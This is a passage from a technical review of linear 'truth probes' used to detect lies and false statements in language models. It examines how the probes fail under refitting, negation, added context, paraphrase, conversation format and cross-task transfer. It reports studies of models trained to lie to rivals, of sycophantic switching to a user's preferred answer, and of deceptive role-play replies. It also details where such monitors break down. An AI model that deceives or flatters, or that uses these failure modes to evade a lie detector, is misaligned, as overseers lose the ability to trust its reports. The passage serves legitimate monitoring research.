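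Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so these figures show only the direction of the bias. Haller and colleagues' probes may be especially prone to this bias because they had no weight decay. Lee and colleagues found that a probe restricted to three dimensions did better than logistic regression on the full activation with 200 or fewer examples, but worse with 500 or more. A restricted probe would be a sensible check for the smaller exam topics.

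The mean-shift result may not apply to answers that a model writes itself. Lee and colleagues supplied the factual and hallucinated answers as text, as truth-probe studies usually do. In a small pilot with answers that Qwen2.5 7B wrote, the direction they had found scored 0.477, about chance.

### How refitting can mislead

Refitting has its own risk, because it changes the probe as well as the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a simple game. A prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Jayabahu trained probes to read the secret value on ally trials, then tested them on rival trials.

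In an experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu trained a probe on one of 15 versions of the prompt and applied it unchanged to the other 14, where its AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. When probes were refitted on each version's ally trials, their AUROC on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. On one version, the original and refitted probes both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, but on the same rival trials the original probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080.

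The reason is that on ally trials the secret value and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe can follow either one, or any mixture, and still be perfect. Suppose that one entry of the activation records the secret and another records the prescribed answer, with 1 and −1 standing for the values 1 and 0:

| Trial | Activation | Score with w = (0.6, 0.4) | Score with w = (0.4, 0.6) |
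|---|---|---|---|
| Ally, secret 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Ally, secret 0 | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
| Rival, secret 1 | (1, −1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Rival, secret 0 | (−1, 1) | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Both probes give identical scores on ally trials, but on rival trials the first has an AUROC of 1 and the second an AUROC of 0. The mixture that training produces depends on how strongly each entry varies. A new prompt can easily change how strongly they vary without making the secret harder to read.

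Training the probe on both kinds of trial removes the ambiguity. In a version of Gemma 2 9B that Jayabahu had trained with rewards to lie to rivals, the probe trained only on ally trials averaged 0.006 at the final layer, while one trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000. The second probe also had about twice as many examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of mixing the two kinds of trial.

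This game differs from a true-or-false test in two ways that affect how its result applies to Haller and colleagues' work. They train and test their refitted probes on the same kind of altered statement, whereas Jayabahu trains on allies and tests on rivals. If another property correlates with truth in both the training and test data, a probe that follows it will have a higher AUROC, not an inverted one. The game also states the secret in the prompt, so it involves no stored knowledge of the world, and the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input.

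So refitting probably can't explain Haller and colleagues' loss the way it explains Jayabahu's 0.080. It could even hide some of the loss. If typos weakened the truth signal but left a plausibility signal intact, a refitted probe could put more weight on plausibility and keep much of its AUROC.

Freezing the probe isn't always safer than refitting it. Jayabahu trained a probe on prompts that stated the value, then applied it to prompts where the model had to infer the value. The frozen probe's AUROC fell to 0.282 in one model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. Jayabahu therefore recommends reporting frozen and refitted scores side by side.

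If a frozen probe scored higher on altered statements than a refitted one, at least part of the refitted probe's loss would have to come from its training. Haller and colleagues report only refitted scores, so this possibility remains untested.

### An experiment that would decide

The experiment needs a single set of facts, each written in its original and altered form, with people checking that both forms make the same claim. All versions of a fact should go into the same data split, so that no probe is trained on one wording of a fact and tested on another. Researchers would then train a regularised probe at every layer and at every token from the alteration onward. They could also add the same short neutral text after both versions and probe its tokens, where the effect of a typo may have faded.

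Searching so many positions will produce some high scores by luck, so the layer and token should be chosen on separate held-out statements. The search must also cover the same number of positions for the original and altered versions. The probes for both versions should be trained on the same number of statements, and the whole procedure should be repeated at several training-set sizes. If the AUROC for altered statements is still rising when the AUROC for the originals has levelled off, the probe for altered statements needs more data. Recording the gap between the scores of true and false statements, and the spread within each group, would show whether the alteration weakened the signal or added noise.

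The final comparison is with the model's own answers to the same altered statements. Because P(True) also depends on the question format, ordinary questions should accompany it. The results would point to different explanations:

| Best refitted probe on altered statements | Model's own answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the original | Stay correct | Earlier probes read the wrong place or had too little data |
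| Matches the original | Get worse | The model carries the information but doesn't use it |
| Scores lower | Stay correct | The information survives where these probes can't read it |
| Scores lower | Get worse | The model has lost at least some of the information |

Existing results cover parts of this table. The AUROC of P(True) also fell in the Llama and OLMo models. P(True) has no layer to choose and no weights to fit, so a badly trained probe can't fully explain the loss. In the 70B Llama model, however, the AUROC of P(True) fell far less than that of the nonlinear probe. The model would be unlikely to keep answering that well if its internal representation had collapsed, so much of the probe's loss there probably comes from the probe itself.

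Shi and colleagues connected activations with answers more directly. They gave a model a changed version of a question and replaced its last-token activation with the one from the original question. In the last quarter of the layers, this produced the correct answer in 87% of cases, compared with 7% when they used the activation from a different question about the same relation. Between 40% and 50% of the way through the network, the figures were 38% and 36%, so the original question's activation had almost no advantage there.

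In these question-answering tasks, the information that decides the answer evidently reaches the last token only in the later layers. A probe that reads the last token at a middle layer could therefore miss it even if the model answers correctly. True-or-false statements may behave differently because they already contain the proposed answer. Repeating the replacement layer by layer in misspelled statements would show where restoring the original activation also restores the model's answer, and whether the misspelling had changed the probe's output at that layer.

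## Does a probe trained on plain statements survive negation, rewording and added context?

Refitting a probe requires labelled examples of each new wording, which nobody has when a model is in everyday use. A working truth detector would therefore have to be a frozen probe, so it matters how well a probe trained on plain statements works when the facts stay the same but their presentation changes, even if only by adding the word "not".

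### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30B, an early Meta model with 60 layers. They trained it on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested it on negated statements about a seventh, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For a second test, they also trained it on the affirmative versions of the test statements and on negated statements about another subject. The table gives the accuracies. Guessing would score about 0.5.

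| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 0.810 | 0.821 | 0.826 |
| Scientific facts, negated | 0.373 | 0.373 | 0.408 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.601 | 0.568 | 0.526 |
| Companies | 0.742 | 0.766 | 0.722 |
| Companies, negated | 0.431 | 0.460 | 0.555 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.596 | 0.629 | 0.567 |

Without the extra training, five of the six results on negated statements are worse than guessing. An accuracy of 0.373 is still informative, because reversing the classifier's answers would give 0.627. On negated facts, the classifier tends to call true statements false and false ones true.

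Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the classifier had learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in even slightly more general settings. The results without extra training support this well. The extra training is a weaker test because it added only 550 negated statements, all about companies, to roughly 16,000 affirmative ones. A classifier could get all 550 wrong and still be right on 97% of its training data.

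### Why the scores turn upside down

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, traced the failure to a second direction in the activations. They approximate the activation for a statement as

a = μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μ is the average activation for statements on the same topic with the same polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. Among affirmative statements, the vector t_P points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones.

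The product τ·p is +1 for both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", and −1 for both "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in Japan". So t_P tracks whether the statement would be true without any "not".

Suppose that we train a difference-in-means probe on affirmative statements only. With p = 1, a true statement lies at μ + (t_G + t_P) and a false one at μ − (t_G + t_P), so apart from its length the probe's direction is

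w = t_G + t_P

For a negated statement p is −1, and the activation minus its average is τ·(t_G − t_P). The probe's score is then

w·(a − μ) = τ·(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = τ·(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

The cross terms cancel whatever the angle between the two vectors, so only their lengths matter. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe correctly gives true negated statements a higher average score than false ones. If the two vectors are equally long, the average scores are the same. If t_P is longer, false negated statements score higher on average.

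Poulis and colleagues measured both parts at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 7, t_P accounts for about 0.38 of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 0.10. At layer 12 each accounts for about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G is ahead. If the two vectors are at right angles, these shares are proportional to their squared lengths, so we can put them straight into the formula:

| Statement | τ | τ·p | Score at layer 7 | Score at layer 12 |
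|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 | −0.48 | −0.66 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0.28 | 0 |

At layer 7, the gap between true and false negated statements has the wrong sign and is 58% as large as the gap between plain ones. If the AUROC on plain statements is 0.999 and the scatter is the same for both kinds of statement, the AUROC on negated statements should be about 0.04, according to the formula that converts a gap into an AUROC.

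The measurements agree with the derivation, although it applies only approximately to the logistic regression probe used by Poulis and colleagues. When they trained the probe on plain city statements and applied it unchanged to negated ones, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, then recovered in the middle layers. The prediction for layer 12 also matches a result from Bürger and colleagues. At that layer of the closely related Llama 3 8B, they found that true and false negated statements did not separate along the direction learned from affirmative ones.

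Early-layer probes separate true plain city statements from false ones, even though these statements all have the same polarity. Poulis and colleagues' description of these probes as capturing mainly sentence polarity therefore can't be quite right. More likely, early layers encode whether Paris and France belong together, and later layers combine this with the "not". The two-direction picture would then describe a stage in the computation, as Poulis and colleagues also argue, rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

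This account doesn't fully explain the results for LLaMA 30B. The classifiers for that model read layers 52 to 60 out of 60, and at a comparable depth in Llama 3.1 8B the general direction is by far the stronger one. One possibility is that older models never form a strong general direction, which is consistent with Bao and colleagues' finding that their frozen probes worked much better on negated statements in Llama 3.1 8B than in Llama 2 7B. Another possibility is that a nonlinear network trained almost entirely on affirmative sentences behaves unpredictably on anything else.

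### Training on both polarities

The formula also suggests fixing this by training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, so that p averages zero. Once we centre each group on its own mean, the t_P terms cancel and the difference between the true and false averages is 2·t_G, the direction we want.

Bürger and colleagues fit t_G and t_P together by least squares on a balanced set of this kind and build a classifier around t_G, which they call TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It has two further parts. A second direction, which separates affirmative from negated statements, lets the classifier use a slightly different threshold for each. The classifier also multiplies the score along t_G by the square root of the number of tokens, because the truth signal is weaker in longer statements. They compared it with logistic regression and with contrast-consistent search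 (CCS), the label-free method described earlier, all trained on affirmative and negated statements:

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| New topics, affirmative and negated | 93.9% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| Statements joined by "and" or "or" | 75.1% | 70.2% | 69.7% |
| Replies in role-play scenarios | 95% | 79% | 73% |

Ordinary logistic regression does as well as TTPD in the first row. So the mixed training data fixes the failure on negation, and TTPD adds little there. The fix is also fairly narrow, since accuracy drops by about 20 points on joined statements, which the training data didn't include.

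TTPD's large advantage in the last row was measured on 104 replies that Llama 3 8B gave in role-play, for example as an estate agent who may or may not have a termite problem to hide. Logistic regression's accuracy on these replies varied by about 8 points between training runs, compared with 2 for TTPD. Bürger and colleagues report 93.8% accuracy for their classifier on these scenarios in slides for the later conference version.

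### Asking whether the statement is correct

Unlike negation, added context leaves the statement itself unchanged. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with the same statements placed between "Is the following correct?" and "Answer:". They trained a separate probe on each format and measured the cosine similarity of the two probes' directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

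For simple city statements, whether plain, negated or joined by "and", the two directions were almost at right angles. Probes trained with differently worded questions, such as one asking for TRUE or FALSE, had closely aligned directions. Asking the model about truth seems to make it represent truth along a different direction.

The control experiments complicate this interpretation:

| Text before the statement | Text after it | Direction compared with the bare statement |
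|---|---|---|
| Is the following correct? | Answer: | Almost at right angles |
| Is the following correct? | Answer. | Much the same as with the colon |
| Is the following correct? | (none) | Closely aligned |
| Read the following sentence. | Answer: | Turned in most layers, but less |
| Green table running bright. | Answer: | Turned in most layers, but less |

The question alone hardly rotated the direction, but a nonsense sentence followed by "Answer:" did. A good part of the rotation therefore seems to come from reading the activation when the model is about to answer. The question about correctness rotates the direction further, but only when "Answer:" follows it. Poulis and colleagues put more weight on the instruction than these controls support, though they report that only the real truth questions changed how well probes transferred between tasks.

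Two probes with perpendicular directions can classify every statement the same way. For example, if truth moves an activation by (1, 1) and falsehood moves it by (−1, −1), a probe that uses only the first coordinate and a probe that uses only the second both separate the statements perfectly. Cosine similarity between probe directions therefore can't show whether a frozen probe will fail on new prompts, so the probe has to be tested on them.

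When Poulis and colleagues did try it, the result depended on the layer and the kind of statement. On plain and negated city statements, the probe trained on bare statements lost a lot of AUROC in some layers and little in others. On statements that require counting, it lost a lot throughout. A probe trained on bare statements can work on questions about simple facts, but the layer has to be checked on that kind of prompt first.

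### Premises, relevant and irrelevant

Added text can also affect whether a statement is likely to be true, in which case the probe's score should change. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) tested whether it changes for the right reasons. Some of their prompts contain a school science question, followed by a few premises labeled "correct" or "incorrect" and then a proposed answer. For example, the question might be whether New York has its shortest day in December or June, and one premise might be that December is winter there.

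They trained one set of probes on prompts without premises and another on prompts with them. For each proposed answer, they scored a version that ends in "correct" and a version that ends in "incorrect", and combined the two into a single probability. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, with logistic regression at its most accurate layer:

| | Trained without premises | Trained with premises |
|---|---|---|
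| Right answer, premises called correct | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Right answer, premises called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Wrong answer, premises called incorrect | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Wrong answer, premises called correct | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Effect of random characters, relative to real premises | 1.04 | 0.52 |
| Effect of unrelated premises, relative to real premises | 0.90 | 0.58 |

Even for the probe trained without premises, the average score for right answers falls from 0.78 to 0.59 when the prompt calls the premises incorrect. This doesn't change which answers are right. For example, the shortest day in New York is in December regardless of the prompt. A frozen truth probe's scores can therefore depend on claims in the prompt as well as on what the model learned in training.

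The last two rows are more worrying. A value of 1 means that irrelevant text moved the score as far as the real premises did. For the probe trained without premises, replacing each premise with random characters had about as large an effect as the premise itself. The measure ignores direction, so it shows that the scores are unstable but not whether they drift consistently towards true or false. Training on prompts with premises roughly halves the effect of irrelevant text, but it remains substantial.

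Another of their datasets consists of descriptions of pictures that the model isn't given. The premise might be "Four children are playing in some water", and the statement to judge "The children are wet". The probe trained without premises gave an average score of 0.67 to statements that follow from the premise when the premise was marked as correct in the prompt, and 0.71 when it was marked as incorrect. A probe sensitive to the premise would have given a clearly lower score in the second case. Schouten and colleagues point to a known flaw in this dataset: the wording of a statement often reveals its label. The probe had probably learned to use that wording.

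An experiment on Llama 2 13B also tested whether the model itself uses the truth direction. Pushing the activations of a premise towards "false" lowered the probe's score for a statement that follows from that premise by up to about ten percentage points. The direction seems to account for some of the premise's effect on later statements, though apparently not all of it.

### How far does context turn the truth direction?

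*How Context Shapes Truth* describes the effect of context as a change in one vector's angle and length. For each statement, the researchers instructed a model to write a text either supporting or refuting it, with or without a relevant passage in the prompt. They recorded the activation just before the model began to write. Subtracting the activation for the false side from the activation for the true side gives a truth vector for that statement, one without context (v) and one with it (v′). They then calculated

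cos θ = (v·v′) / (|v|·|v′|)

relative magnitude = |v′| / |v|

They did this for four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on eight collections of statements, including political and scientific claims with fact-checking articles as context. In the early layers the two vectors were roughly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B the angle began to fall around layer 9 and was smallest near layer 15, while in the two smaller models it was smallest between layers 20 and 25. The angle never reached zero. The relative magnitude in the last layer ranged from 0.85 to 1.34 and was usually slightly above 1.

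For a frozen probe that reads along v, rotating the vector by θ multiplies the gap along v by cos θ, and lengthening the vector multiplies the gap by the relative magnitude. An original gap of 3 standard deviations, for example, gives an AUROC of 0.98. If context rotates the vector by 60 degrees and lengthens it by a factor of 1.2, the gap shrinks to 3 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.8 standard deviations and the AUROC falls to 0.90. The largest relative magnitude reported here, 1.34, would offset a rotation of only about 42 degrees. By this estimate, a frozen probe is most likely to work in the middle layers, where the angle is smallest.

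The angles may make the probe look better than it is, however, because these vectors probably contain more than truth. The vector v is the difference between supporting and refuting for a true statement, and the reverse for a false one. If the model represents the instruction to support or refute along its own direction, both v and v′ contain that direction, which makes them look more similar than their truth components are. Averaging the angles over many statements doesn't remove this effect.

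Much of the turning also happens when the added text is irrelevant to the statement. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, passages that contradicted what the model had learned turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than five kinds of irrelevant text, which ranged from random characters to shuffled passages. Passages that agreed with what it had learned turned the vector between 10 degrees less and 2 degrees more than the irrelevant text did. This fits the results for premises, where random characters could move a probe as far as real information could.

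### When the false statement comes earlier

In all of these tests, the statement or the model's verdict on it comes at the end of the prompt, but in a conversation it may come several sentences earlier. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in which an assistant asserts the statement, and into longer ones with small talk afterwards. They tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral's Ministral 8B.

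Probes trained on bare statements carried over well to the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones. TTPD failed in a similar way, so training on both affirmative and negated statements doesn't help here. Training on short conversations didn't help either, which means the conversational style wasn't the obstacle. The probe reads the activation at the last token, which has little to do with the earlier claim after a few lines of small talk.

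To fix this, they ended every prompt, in training and in testing, with the same sentence asking the model to consider whether the conversation contained truths or lies. This greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations but slightly lowered accuracy on some of the short ones. A control sentence asking the model to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from reading the activations at the same final words in every prompt. David and colleagues got a similar benefit with misspelled requests when they added a fixed text and read the activation at its end.

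Before scoring, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens subtract the average activation for each topic and format, which requires a batch of conversations of the same kind. They acknowledge that a detector scoring a single conversation has no such average to subtract. It would need another way to set its threshold.

### Paraphrase

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports the largest drop from rewording. In all five models tested, the probe's AUROC falls from at least 0.9997 on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible wrong answers, then trained the probe to identify which copy produced an activation, not whether a statement was true.

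The near-perfect starting score may come partly from the probe detecting which copy produced the activation, regardless of what that copy had learned. When Zolfaghari trained two more copies on random data unrelated to honesty, a probe could tell them apart with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The direction that separated them was nearly orthogonal to the honesty direction, which is somewhat reassuring, but each pair of copies could differ in its own arbitrary way. In the original models, before this training, probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of only 0.72 to 0.84.

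The paraphrase result is also hard to reconcile with the same study's result on MMLU exam questions. The probe still had an AUROC above 0.99 in four of the five models when it was applied unchanged to those questions. They differ from the training questions in both subject and wording, so a probe that relied on the phrasing of its training questions should have failed on them too.

The amount of rewording made no visible difference either. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUROC was 0.587 after swapping individual words, 0.593 after restructuring the sentence and 0.579 after translating it into another language and back. If the rewording caused the drop, we would expect light edits to lower the AUROC less than heavy ones. Some other difference between the paraphrase test and the original test, such as how the activations were collected, seems at least as likely a cause. With 106 questions at each level,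 the standard error is roughly 0.04 to 0.06, so small differences between levels would not show up, but the drop of 0.4 under the lightest edits is too large to be noise.

Jayabahu's results are more encouraging, because frozen probes for a secret value worked well on new versions of the prompt. But the prompt stated the secret, so the model didn't need to recognise a known fact in unfamiliar words.

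A direct test would train a truth probe on one natural wording of known facts and apply it to the other wordings without retraining. Haller and colleagues' altered statements would do for a first attempt, since only the scores from the unretrained probe are missing.

### Translation

Translation is a harder test for a frozen probe because nearly every token changes. Ahmad and colleagues got good results outside English, but they trained a separate probe for each language. Each language could have its own truth direction, so we can't tell from these results whether a probe trained in one language would work in another.

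Their claims would suit a frozen test because each one exists in every language. One could train a probe on half of the claims in English, test it on the other half in French, and compare it with a probe trained on French. If the English probe scored almost as well as the French one, the two languages would share a usable truth direction. If it scored near 0.5, it would be useless on French text, even if the model could state the facts correctly. The comparison should cover every layer, since the negation and context results both suggest that a probe can fail in early layers and work in middle ones.

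## Does a truth probe carry over to other subjects and tasks?

In everyday use, a frozen probe would also be applied to subjects and tasks missing from its training data. Whether it would still work depends on how models represent truth. One view is that a capable model has a single general truth direction, which a good probe will find whatever subject it is trained on. Marks and Tegmark's probe supports this view, since it was trained on number comparisons and then classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The opposing view is that a model has many truth directions, each tied to a kind of task, so a probe trained on one task would transfer poorly to others.

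Part of the disagreement comes from differences in the data. Most of the evidence for a general direction comes from short statements written by researchers, while most of the evidence for separate directions comes from answers generated by the models.

### Answers that models write themselves

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answer questions from ten datasets, including trivia, maths problems, film reviews and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. They labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label. The probes worked best at the token where the answer appears, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral 7B Instruct, reading that token instead of the last token raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia and from 0.74 to 0.92 on maths.

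Most probes still scored above 0.5 on datasets they hadn't been trained on. Orgad and colleagues then compared them with a baseline that needs no probe, the lowest raw score the model gave to any token of its answer. The probes rarely beat this baseline except when transferred between tasks that need similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall. Orgad and colleagues conclude that truthfulness is "skill-specific".

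Comparing a transferred probe with the baseline is a reasonable way to test whether the probe is useful, but a poor way to test whether two tasks share a direction. For Mistral 7B Instruct, the baseline ranges from 0.48 on one set of pronoun questions to 0.87 on film reviews, so a transferred probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would beat the baseline on the pronoun questions but fall below it on the reviews. The evaluation also counts an inverted AUROC of 0.3 as 0.7, which makes the probes look better than they are.

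*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), reports a similar test on seven question sets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths. The main results are for Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Probes transferred among three sets that test factual recall, but the biology and maths probes worked poorly elsewhere. For most pairs of probes, the cosine similarity was below 0.5. The researchers also trained sparse probes, which set most weights to zero, and most pairs shared less than 15% of their nonzero positions. The pair that transferred best had a cosine similarity above 0.7 and an overlap above 30%.

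Azizian and colleagues call these geometries of truth "irreconcilable", which is a stronger claim than the cosine similarities support. Two random directions in the 3,584-dimensional activation space would rarely have a cosine above 0.05, so a pair with a cosine of 0.4 is much more similar than chance would explain. The sparse probes are also hard to interpret, because sparse training tends to keep one of several entries that carry the same information and drop the rest. The probes' failure to transfer is better evidence for the claim than their geometry.

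Even those failures concern whether a model answered correctly, which a probe can partly predict from how hard the question is. In the data from Orgad and colleagues, a probe that read the end of the question, before Mistral 7B Instruct had written anything, reached 0.76 on trivia and 0.72 on maths. Biology questions and sums are probably hard for largely different reasons, so a probe that relies on difficulty could fail to transfer between them even if the model has a perfectly general truth direction.

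### More plausible falsehoods

Statements written by researchers can instead be too easy to classify. In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on Llama 2 7B and got 82.8% accuracy, close to the original 83.0%. But they object to false statements such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model is unlikely to write.

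They built two more realistic kinds of data. For the first, they filled each sentence template with every available wrong value, measured the perplexity of each result, and favoured wrong values with low perplexity. They dropped a fact if its true version ranked too high in perplexity, since the model probably hadn't learned it. For the second, they collected the model's own answers to questions. The earlier results held up only partly, and generalising to text written by the model remained difficult.

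The threshold may explain some of that difficulty. Azaria and Mitchell had already improved accuracy on sentences OPT generated by raising the threshold, and in the repeated experiment the AUROC on those sentences was 0.77, although accuracy was only 64%.

Probes can also fail to transfer when researchers supply the answers. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) gave small models right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. They computed a direction for each subject by averaging the difference between the activations for right and wrong answers over 50 questions. In two models, the directions for school science, biology and TruthfulQA's common misconceptions were nearly at right angles, with cosines within 0.15 of zero. In a third, they partly lined up. The science direction picked out right answers in other exam subjects, beating the models' own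 probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points, but it failed on TruthfulQA. With only 50 questions per direction, estimation errors alone would push the cosines towards zero, so here too the transfer results deserve more weight than the cosines.

### Harder statements about the same cities

Poulis and colleagues kept the subject fixed and made the statements harder. Their easiest counting statements list two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." A model can judge these without counting, by checking whether both cities are in the named country. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on two-city statements had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city statements, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on those (chance is 0.5).

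The obstacle seems to be counting rather than the longer sentences that come with longer lists. When Poulis and colleagues trained and tested probes on lists of each length, the AUROC dropped as soon as the list reached three cities and hardly fell further at four and five.

Arithmetic shows the same pattern. A probe trained on sums with one operation did much worse on sums with two operations and worse again with three. A probe trained on two operations still scored below 0.65 on three. The model may contribute as much to these failures as the probe does. With one prompt format, even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 on held-out ones, so the model may not have worked out the answer.

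The same experiments contain some of the best evidence for a general truth direction. The probe trained on one-operation sums averaged 0.96 on plain, negated and joined statements about cities. The two sets of statements have almost nothing in common except that each statement is true or false. In these tests, changing the difficulty lowered the probe's scores more than changing the subject did.

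### Why poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out a flaw in the argument for separate directions. A probe learns whatever best separates its training data, so if a task has a strong truth signal of its own, the probe may use mostly that signal and little of a weaker one that all tasks share.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose one general entry of the activation averages 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones in every task. Each task also has its own entry, which averages 3 for true statements and −3 for false ones in that task, and zero in the others. All entries have random scatter with a standard deviation of 1. A difference-in-means probe trained on task A gives the general entry a weight of 1 and A's own entry a weight of 3. A probe trained on task B does the same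 with B's entry, so the cosine between the two probes is 0.1.

The table gives the AUROCs for this model, and for another that has no general entry.

| Model | Probe | Task A | Task B | New task C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General entry | Trained on A | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| General entry | Reads only the general entry | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| General entry | Trained on A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
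| No general entry | Trained on A | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No general entry | Trained on A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

In the model with a general entry, the probe trained on A transfers badly even though a direction that works on every task exists. A probe trained on both tasks gets excellent results on both in either model, but in the model without a general entry it does so by adding two unrelated signals. We can distinguish the two models only by testing the probe on a task it wasn't trained on.

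### Five types of truth and two types of lie

Ying and colleagues propose that both camps are right, and that models have truth directions ranging from very general to very specific. Their main tests use Llama 3.3 70B and five types of truth:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides |
| Empirical | Water boils at 100°C at sea level |
| Logical | If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C |
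| Fictional | Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor |
| Ethical | I told the jury the correct information |

Linear probes had an AUROC above 0.95 within each type and also transferred well between types. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

The probes failed on two further datasets. The sycophancy data began with science and maths questions that the model answered on its own. The model then saw each question again from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. If the model switched from its original answer to the user's, that counted as a lie. This happened in only 8.5% of cases. For comparison, each lie was paired with a case in which the user preferred the model's original answer. The "expectation-inverted" data presented Azaria and Mitchell's statements after a request to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects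 false statements, so Ying and colleagues labelled the true ones as lies.

Probes trained on the five types of truth scored about 0.55 on both datasets. In the other direction, a probe trained on the expectation-inverted data scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. But a single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best individual probe.

That last result is harder to interpret because the labels don't always mean factual truth. In the expectation-inverted data, "The city of Paris is in France" would count as a lie, so a perfect detector of factual truth would have an AUROC of 0. A probe that succeeds both there and on ordinary statements must depend on the instruction as well as the facts, and role-play or compliance may explain why the other probes failed. The sycophancy result is easier to interpret because it changed little when Ying and colleagues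 kept only questions that the model had first answered correctly, so that every lie was also factually wrong.

Training a model to be a chatbot seems to contribute to the probes' failure on sycophancy. Probes trained on other types of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, but 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Two Qwen models showed a similar difference only with much stronger probe regularisation, so the difference may depend on how the probe is trained.

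### A better measure of similarity

The ordinary cosine gives every entry of two probes the same importance. But Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions. In the other directions the activations hardly vary, so the probe's weights there are mostly noise with little effect on its scores. They therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine similarity:

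cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / ( √(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B) )

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which measures how much they vary in each direction. If the activations varied equally in all directions, this would be the ordinary cosine.

Two probes with weights (1, 5) and (1, −5) have an ordinary cosine of −24/26, or −0.92, so they look almost opposite. But if the first entry of the activations has a variance of 1 and the second only 0.0001, the numerator becomes 1 − 0.0025 and the denominator 1 + 0.0025. The Mahalanobis cosine is then 0.995, and the two probes score nearly every statement alike.

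Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Ying and colleagues leave the theoretical explanation to future work, but much of it follows from the formula. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores on the test statements, and the denominator is the product of the scores' standard deviations, so the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the scores. If the probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's statements almost perfectly, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores must also rank them well.

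The measure is therefore useful for diagnosing a failed transfer, but it can't predict one in a domain without labels because it needs a probe trained on that domain. It also weakens the geometric evidence for separate directions. The ordinary cosines that Azizian and colleagues report had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, so they account for only 35% of its variation. Small cosines may partly reflect noise in directions that don't matter, though this doesn't explain the failed transfers.

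### Erasing directions

If general and specific directions coexist, it should be possible to remove one kind and still find the other. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all domains, deleted its direction from the activations, and trained another on what was left. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading scenarios. The next four also worked across the domains. After removing more than a dozen shared directions, they trained probes on single domains. Most of these still did well on their own domain but were close to chance on the others.

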